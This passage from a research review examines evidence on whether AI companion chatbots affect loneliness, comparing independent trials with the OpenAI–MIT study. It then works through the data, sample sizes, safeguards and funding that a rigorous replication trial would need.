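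These participants also knew what the researchers had asked them to do. But people trying a widely promoted remedy for loneliness would more likely expect it to help, so expectations don't easily explain why they felt worse. It is harder to tell whether they felt worse because of the AI or because they were focusing on their personal problems every day. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", and keeping a diary might do the same. A third group that wrote about their lives without AI would have helped separate the two explanations.

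#### Word games and human strangers

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Princeton University and the US National Science Foundation funded the work, and the two researchers declare no competing interests. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

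This null result is weak evidence. With the 155 people who finished, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, over four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. Word games are also solitary, so Replika could do no worse than Wordle and still take up time people might have spent with friends.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but they did not score significantly better on a separate questionnaire about social health. This is a reason to be cautious about studies in which people judged the benefits for themselves, such as Maples and colleagues' survey of Replika users.

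beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reproduces the abstract of a preregistered trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, who compared a highly supportive chatbot with a human being. According to Osmonbekov, first-year students who texted the chatbot every day became no less lonely. Loneliness did fall among those who texted a randomly chosen person, as Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, also reports. A chatbot therefore seems a poor substitute when a willing person is available, but many people turn to one precisely because nobody is.

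Some other results are more favourable. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and became less lonely, but does not mention a comparison group. Without one, the improvement is as hard to interpret as the small fall in loneliness during the OpenAI–MIT trial. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions improved users' mental health but might harm their relationships with other people.

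### Warm and cold chatbots

The OpenAI–MIT trial also compared different versions of a chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with much finer control. They used Llama 3.1, a model from Meta that anyone can download, so they could alter it without a company's help. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model friendlier when added to its internal calculations, and applied it at five strengths:

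*altered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector*

At a steering strength of λ = 1, the model was warm, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. OpenAI and MIT had instead used written instructions to give their voices a personality, which a user can partly undo by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, the warmth of models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's warmth shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

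The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five strengths and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten finished, and dropout didn't differ between the groups.

The team came from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the non-profit Meedan and Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert workers. The paper's closing statements cover the authors' tasks and the public data but don't name a funder. The institute later accepted money from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, a separate research fund.

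After four weeks, warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly in their effects on emotional health or on a combined score for loneliness and social contact. The confidence intervals rule out differences of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is firmer evidence that a chatbot's manner has little effect on loneliness than the OpenAI–MIT trial, which found no significant difference between voices.

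People who discussed their feelings with the model ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out which topic was responsible, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. By this comparison, political conversations had helped and emotional ones had made no difference, so the researchers suggest that emotional conversations are a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful.

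That interpretation is tentative because participants were not randomly assigned to the studies. The reported benefit of political conversation, 0.09, is almost at the bottom of its confidence interval (0.08 to 0.25), so one of the figures may be a misprint. Everyone in the four-week trial talked to a chatbot, so, like the OpenAI–MIT study, it had no comparison group that didn't use one.

### Relief after a conversation

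The clearest benefits come from studies that ask people how they feel within minutes of using a chatbot. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues ran several such experiments for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). They write in the working paper that Harvard Business School, where De Freitas teaches marketing, provided part of the funding, and they name no other funder.

According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas became interested after a start-up's investors told him that its app made users less lonely. He then built his own chatbot with OpenAI's GPT-3. The conversation with investors shows that businesses can influence what academics study without paying them, though it isn't a conflict of interest.

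According to Knowledge at Wharton, when the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions, a deliberately useless version had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful but unemotional one reduced it a little. Talking for 15 minutes with a helpful and empathetic version reduced loneliness significantly, about as much as talking to another person did. The useless version makes this result more convincing, because if people had reported feeling better only to please the researchers, they should have done so after talking to that version too.

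*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) includes an experiment in which participants talked to a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt better each time. It also includes an analysis of app reviews, which is weaker evidence because reviewers choose whether to write.

De Freitas told Harvard Thinking that people were no less lonely at the start of the next day, but he thought the relief was worth celebrating, especially since the loneliest people benefited most. Regression to the mean could explain part of their larger improvement. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replied that relief wearing off overnight suggests "addictive technology".

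Short-term relief is compatible with the disappointing results of longer trials. Suppose someone's loneliness is 50 out of 100 every morning and drops to 43 after a chat. A researcher who measures it right after each chat will find an improvement every time, while one who measures it only on Monday mornings will find none.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long study felt more positive right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100. The difference shrank over the month, so even immediate benefits may fade with repeated use.

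### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries over 12 months, much longer than any of these trials lasted. Hedrih gives the sample as 2,149 people. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection later.

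The findings that lonely people turn to chatbots and that chatbot users become lonelier come from different measures, so together they don't clearly form a vicious circle. A single question is also more sensitive to a bad day than a longer questionnaire, as Folk and Dunn acknowledge when they call the broader measure more stable. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) was less careful, reporting that the research gave "a pretty clear no" on whether chatbots make people less lonely.

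Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can show which change came first. They can't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that both leads someone to use a chatbot and slowly makes them lonelier. According to The Star, the researchers also tracked major life events, which helps account for the most obvious of these causes.

Some of the independent studies share researchers. Folk and Dunn also worked on the trial with human strangers. Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao, who worked on the deactivation experiment, had also studied companion apps. Zhang compares such apps to a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. Researchers can become attached to an idea even without sponsor funding, which is one reason the preregistration of both trials matters.

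### Attachment and the loss of a chatbot

OpenAI and MIT were worried about other outcomes besides loneliness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew more attached to warm chatbots as the novelty wore off. On a 100-point scale, participants rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose in every group, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. On average, sadness was 6 points higher with warm chatbots.

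About 23% of participants liked their chatbot less over time but became sadder at parting from it, which the researchers interpret as an early sign of dependency. They calculated how much warmth added to this risk:

*number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with warm chatbots − share affected with cold ones)*

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The figure was 11 for people who discussed emotions with a warm chatbot, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. "Harm" is a strong word for this pattern, because even a tiny fall in one rating and a tiny rise in another counted.

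When the trial ended, 44% of participants used some of their own time to say goodbye to the chatbot. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, which implies that about 28% of the one-time group said goodbye. Much of this was therefore probably politeness.

Guingrich and Graziano found even less evidence that users struggle to give up a chatbot. In the four weeks after their study, only 14 of 65 Replika users kept using the app at all, compared with 40 of the 65 people who had played word games. But a researcher had chosen the app for them, and people who seek out a companion themselves may find it much harder to leave.

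Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* reports that De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, and OpenAI introduced GPT-5, reportedly colder than its predecessor, in August 2025. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% of the total in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed a sense of loss, about 20% in the Replika forums and about 15% in the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health.

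The updates were close to a natural experiment, because users didn't choose when they happened. But the percentages count posts, not people. If upset Replika users began posting four times as often and everyone else kept posting at the same rate, the share of negative posts would rise from 13% to about 38% with no increase in the number of upset users. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users may be unusually heavy users and that using words such as "depressed" doesn't establish a diagnosis.

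He recommends that companies avoid updates that change a chatbot's warmth. This is hard to reconcile with Moore and colleagues' advice that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing affection for users. If both are right about the risks, a company that has already sold a warm chatbot can hurt attached users by changing it, but keeping it the same can lead more users to become attached.

### Comparison with the OpenAI–MIT findings

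In this table, "agrees" refers to the direction of a result. Studies that agree may still differ in the size of the effect or in how well they establish a cause.

| Independent result | OpenAI–MIT finding | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: less loneliness and more contact after two weeks without AI | Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less | Agrees, and adds a group that stopped using AI |
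| Zhao and colleagues: no greater benefit for people who used ChatGPT longer each day | Outcomes were worse with longer daily use | Disagrees, although both studies measured time roughly |
| Fréget and colleagues: more loneliness and more dinners alone with daily personal conversations | Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all groups | Disagrees on loneliness and agrees on contact, but only the French trial had a group that carried on as usual |
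| Kirk and colleagues: no significant effect of a warm manner on loneliness and social contact | No significant effect of voice | Agrees |
| Kirk and colleagues: more attachment to warm chatbots | No significant effect of voice on emotional dependence | Disagrees, with a different measure of attachment |
| Guingrich and Graziano: no significant difference between Replika and word games | No group without a chatbot | Measures something else |
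| Li and colleagues: less loneliness after texting a person daily, but not a chatbot | No group with a human partner | Measures something else |
| De Freitas and colleagues: less loneliness straight after a conversation | Loneliness measured weekly | Measures something else |
| Folk and Dunn: greater use preceded loneliness, and weaker social connection preceded greater use | Heavier users were lonelier, and people with fewer contacts used the chatbot more | Agrees, over a longer period |
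| Harvard Gazette, on Reddit posts: distress when a chatbot's personality changed | Heavy voice users were slightly more likely to expect distress at such a change | Agrees, among people who may be unusually attached |

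## What an independent replication would require

None of these independent studies repeated the OpenAI–MIT work. The researchers used other chatbots, questionnaires or comparison groups, so where their results differ from the trial's, it is hard to tell whether the trial was wrong or they measured something else.

Outsiders could test the work more directly in four ways. They could reanalyse the original data, repeat the method with new participants (a direct replication), or test the same idea with a different method (a conceptual replication). For the log study, they could also run OpenAI's classifiers on ChatGPT conversations.

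| Check | What it could show | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis of the trial | Whether the published results follow from the data | Each participant's scores, group, time spent and reason for any exclusion |
| Rerun of the log analysis | Whether emotional use is as rare and concentrated as reported | ChatGPT conversations, or OpenAI's agreement to run their code |
| Direct replication of the trial | Whether new participants show the same pattern | The same version of ChatGPT, and from 1,200 to several thousand people |
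| Conceptual replication | Whether the findings hold for other chatbots and measures | A chatbot whose version and behaviour researchers can control |

### What OpenAI and MIT released

Another team could copy much of the trial from the published report. Fang and colleagues print all the items from the four main questionnaires, the personality instructions for both voices and the daily conversation topics. They also put the prompts for their extra classifiers in a public repository. Some secondary measures would be harder to copy. For example, the researchers cut an attachment questionnaire from 18 items to 9 without saying which they kept.

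OpenAI (2025) published the prompts for the log study in a separate repository, under a licence that lets anyone reuse and change them. The repository is about 20 kilobytes, far too small to hold the results for 3 million conversations.

The most important gap is the participants' data. Fang and colleagues do not offer other researchers the survey answers or their statistical analysis code in the main text of the trial report. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the experiment in which people gave up AI assistants, say their data and code are available online.

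### Reanalysing the trial

Reanalysis would be the cheapest of the four checks and the least intrusive, because it doesn't require access to the participants' conversations. The data should cover all 2,539 people who enrolled, since the published results leave out 1,558 of them.

Independent researchers would first need to find out why the standard errors in the March 2025 report appear too small. Anyone with the data file and the code could probably do this in an afternoon. They could also compare the voices without adjusting for time spent, and test how much the results depend on the exclusion rules. If people who dropped out had answered some of the weekly surveys, those answers would show whether they were getting lonelier when they left.

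The data could also settle whether a little-noticed finding is real. Fang and colleagues report that people whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended up 0.17 points lonelier, about four times the difference between voice and text. This came from an exploratory analysis with dozens of predictors, so it may be a fluke. But they assigned the male- and female-sounding voices at random, so a simple comparison among voice users would be a fair test.

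Survey scores reveal much less about participants than conversations do. Age, gender and marital status together could still identify a few people, but giving ages in bands would reduce that risk. Participants agreed to let the researchers analyse their individual data, but whether MIT can share the data depends on the wording of the consent form and on MIT's agreement with OpenAI. If MIT can't share the file, it could run other researchers' code on it and return the results.

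### Rerunning the log analysis

Phang and colleagues kept only labels from the log study, but OpenAI could still release a table with one row per anonymous user, showing how many conversations the person had and how many contained each cue. Outsiders could then check whether the people who seek support most often are also the ones the chatbot most often calls by pet names.

A full rerun should use a random sample of all users, in several languages, instead of concentrating on the heaviest users of voice. Before that, the researchers would need to measure the classifiers' errors. At least two people should label each test conversation without seeing the classifier's answer, and none of them should work for the developer. The researchers could then correct the raw count with a standard formula:

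*corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Sensitivity is the share of emotional conversations that the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of all conversations, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.8%. Corrected for these errors, the rate of emotional conversations is about 1.3%. If the specificity is 99%, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms would account for every flag.

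Telling these two cases apart takes a large test set. In 5,000 unemotional conversations, the better classifier would raise about 10 false alarms and the worse one about 50. In a test of 100 conversations, both might raise none.

Researchers who run the classifiers on a newer language model should also run them on the old one, using the same conversations, or they could mistake a change in the classifier for a change in users.

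### When the product is no longer available

A direct replication would need the version of ChatGPT that the participants used, which ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that model in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after they objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI said that by early 2026 only 0.1% of users chose it each day. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

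Universities can't get GPT-4o back through their own ChatGPT workspaces either. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers them some older models for a limited period, but not this one.

GPT-4o has remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build it into their own programs, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that the company planned to withdraw the text-only version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API on 16 February.

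An independent team would need access to the ChatGPT product as well as the model. Participants used the ChatGPT app, with its memory, voice mode and default instructions, but Fang and colleagues published only the few sentences they had added for the two voices. A team using the API could come fairly close to the text version, but the voices would be harder to reproduce. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o, so the team would need the version from the months of the trial. OpenAI could solve most of these problems by archiving dated versions of ChatGPT, with their instructions, for approved researchers.

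An exact repeat would still be useful, even though hardly anyone uses the old model now. If researchers test only a newer chatbot and get a different result, they won't know whether the original finding was a fluke or the product had changed. Randomly assigning some people to the old version and others to the new one would show which it was.

Models may also change too fast for long trials. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT the following February, so a six-month trial that began at launch would barely have finished in time.

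Researchers could instead test whether a finding holds across many models. The precision of the average result then depends on the number of models as well as the number of people:

*standard error = √(variance between models / number of models + variance from sampling people)*

If the true effect varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 0.05, a trial of two models will have a standard error of at least 0.035, however many people take part. With ten models, the minimum falls to 0.016.

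Downloadable models such as Llama, which Kirk and colleagues used in their trial of warm and cold chatbots, are the easiest to preserve because anyone can keep a copy and run it unchanged years later. But trials that use them are less realistic, because a research team's version of Llama lacks the features and familiarity of the apps people already turn to for company.

### How many people a trial needs

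The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. The usual formula for comparing two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is:

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²*

Here *d* is the difference between groups, measured in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between starting and final scores. Starting scores help because they explain much of the variation in final scores. In the March 2025 report, neutral-voice users ended up 0.04 points less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time using the chatbot. Starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, so *d* is about 0.05. The regression explained 75% of the variation in final loneliness, which implies that *r* was roughly 0.85.

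| Difference to detect | No adjustment for starting scores | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 per group | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 800 | 440 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 200 | 110 |

The OpenAI–MIT trial ended with about 330 people using each of the three forms of ChatGPT. If the true difference is 0.05, a trial of that size has only a 23% chance of detecting it, even with the adjustment. A faithful repeat would therefore usually look like a failure, because it would find a significant difference only if its estimate were 0.08 or more, at least 60% above the true difference. Researchers should instead decide beforehand how close the new estimate must be to the old one, and combine the two estimates.

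Checking the link between heavy use and loneliness would take much less data. With corrected standard errors, about 1,200 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an association as large as the original. But participants in a direct replication would again choose how long to talk, so finding the same correlation would make it more reliable without explaining it.

A difference of 0.05 is also too small for most people to notice, so 0.10 is a more sensible target for a new trial. Zhao and colleagues found a difference of about 0.10, but they had planned their experiment to detect one of 0.3. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, a statistically significant estimate of that effect tends to be too high, so their result needs replication too.

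#### Recruiting the people most at risk

Suppose a chatbot makes one user in ten lonelier by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.05 standard deviations. Without adjustment, a trial of ordinary users would need 6,300 people per group to detect it, while a trial that recruited only the affected tenth would need 63 per group.

No screening questionnaire would identify them perfectly, but about 250 people per study group would be enough even if only half of the recruits were affected people. Phang and colleagues themselves urge researchers to focus on people who use chatbots far more than average. The study should also include many lonely people. Many of them will feel better by the end anyway because of regression to the mean, and a comparison group would show how much of the improvement that explains.

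### A better trial

The most useful new trial would randomise the amount of use. The obvious design, asking some people to talk to a chatbot for an hour a day, is hard to defend if the researchers suspect that long use causes harm. It is particularly risky for lonely volunteers, who may struggle to stop afterwards.

It would be safer to recruit people who already talk to a chatbot for an hour a day and randomly assign them to continue as usual, keep to a limit of 20 minutes or stop altogether. Nobody would use the chatbot more than they had chosen to. Zhao and colleagues balanced their groups by how heavily people used ChatGPT and how long they had had an account, and a new trial could do the same for loneliness. The effect of time would then be:

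*effect per minute = difference in outcome between groups / difference in average daily minutes*

If people with the limit used the chatbot for 30 minutes less and ended up 0.06 standard deviations less lonely, the estimated effect would be 0.002 standard deviations per minute. This assumes that the limit affects loneliness only by reducing chatbot use. If people found the limit humiliating or spent the time on another app, the estimate would include those effects too.

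Even a small trial of this kind would be a strong test of the popular reading of the 2025 results, that more chatbot use makes people lonelier. In the March 2025 report, each extra minute of use a day was associated with about 0.017 standard deviations more loneliness. If the extra minutes caused all of that difference and the relationship is linear, cutting 20 minutes a day would reduce loneliness by about 0.34 standard deviations. A trial could detect that effect with fewer than 140 people per group, without any adjustment. If a well-run trial of that size found no effect, the popular reading would probably be wrong.

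Stopping chatbot use can also hurt people, since some may rely on it during a crisis. The researchers would need to screen for suicide risk, offer human support and let people resume use without losing their payment. A safety board outside the research team should have the power to stop the trial. The OpenAI–MIT team gave participants mental health resources with every survey. That is a reasonable minimum for a month of light use, but not for six months with vulnerable people.

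A trial of cutting back would show what happens to established users, but not to people downloading a companion app for the first time. Trials with new users are still possible, but Zhao and colleagues point out that these trials will get harder as fewer people remain who have never used AI.

#### Baselines, follow-up and measures

The researchers should measure emotional dependence before they change anyone's use, then monthly for at least six months. They should also use an intention-to-treat analysis, even though this usually understates the effect on people who comply. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey had fully complied. Compliance would probably be lower over six months.

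Questionnaires alone aren't enough, because participants will know whether they have given up a chatbot. With their consent, software could count their calls and messages to other people without recording the content. A friend or partner could also report how often they see the participant. These measures would miss some contact, such as conversations at home, but they don't depend on how the participant hopes the trial will turn out. The comparison group could give up something else, such as a news app, so that both groups make an effort.

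### Paying for the trial without giving up control

A six-month trial would be expensive. To detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, researchers would need 800 people per group if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7. If one person in five doesn't comply and one in five drops out, that rises to about 1,600 per group, or 4,800 in total for three groups.

Zhao and colleagues offered people $40 a week to stop, which would come to $1,040 each over 26 weeks. With half as much for those who cut back and $150 for everyone who answers the surveys, payments to participants alone would total about $3.2 million, more than three times the largest grant OpenAI offers for research on teenagers. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to enrol 625, and at that rate the new trial would have to screen about 61,000. If the effect among heavy users is twice as large, the payments and the number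 of people screened would both fall to a quarter of these figures.

Few universities could afford this, and a single developer that paid for all of it would have considerable influence. A pooled fund from several developers and a government would reduce the damage that any one contributor could do by withdrawing. Some bias would remain, because every chatbot company would prefer to hear that chatbots are harmless, so an independent panel should choose the projects. The Alignment Project, which OpenAI helps fund and for which a UK government institute selects the projects, shows that a developer will accept such terms.

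The contract matters as much as who funds the study. It should require the developer to supply the chatbot for the whole trial and bar the developer from delaying or vetoing publication. OpenAI has already accepted the publication of negative results in its children's safety network. It would be harder to get a developer to provide access to data and promise to keep an old model running.

#### Fixing the plan and keeping the data elsewhere

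The researchers should submit the trial as a registered report, which means a journal reviews the question and methods before they collect any data and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. If OpenAI and MIT had done this, reviewers could have asked them to add a group without a chatbot before their trial began. Ordinary preregistration doesn't include this review. Review can take months, and the developer may replace its model in the meantime, so the team could get the design approved first and name the exact model on the day the trial starts.

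A university archive or public statistics office, not the developer, should hold the survey answers and the list of who is in which group. The statisticians could write their code while the groups are labelled only A, B and C, and learn which is which after they have finished. The developer would have to see the conversations to run the chatbot, but it wouldn't need to know how lonely each person was.

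Keeping the chatbot unchanged for six months creates a safety problem. If the developer discovers in the second month that the model encourages delusions, it must be able to protect participants, even if that complicates the experiment. The contract should let the developer fix dangerous faults for everyone at the same time, provided that it gives the archive a dated record of every change. The researchers could then check whether the results shifted after each change.
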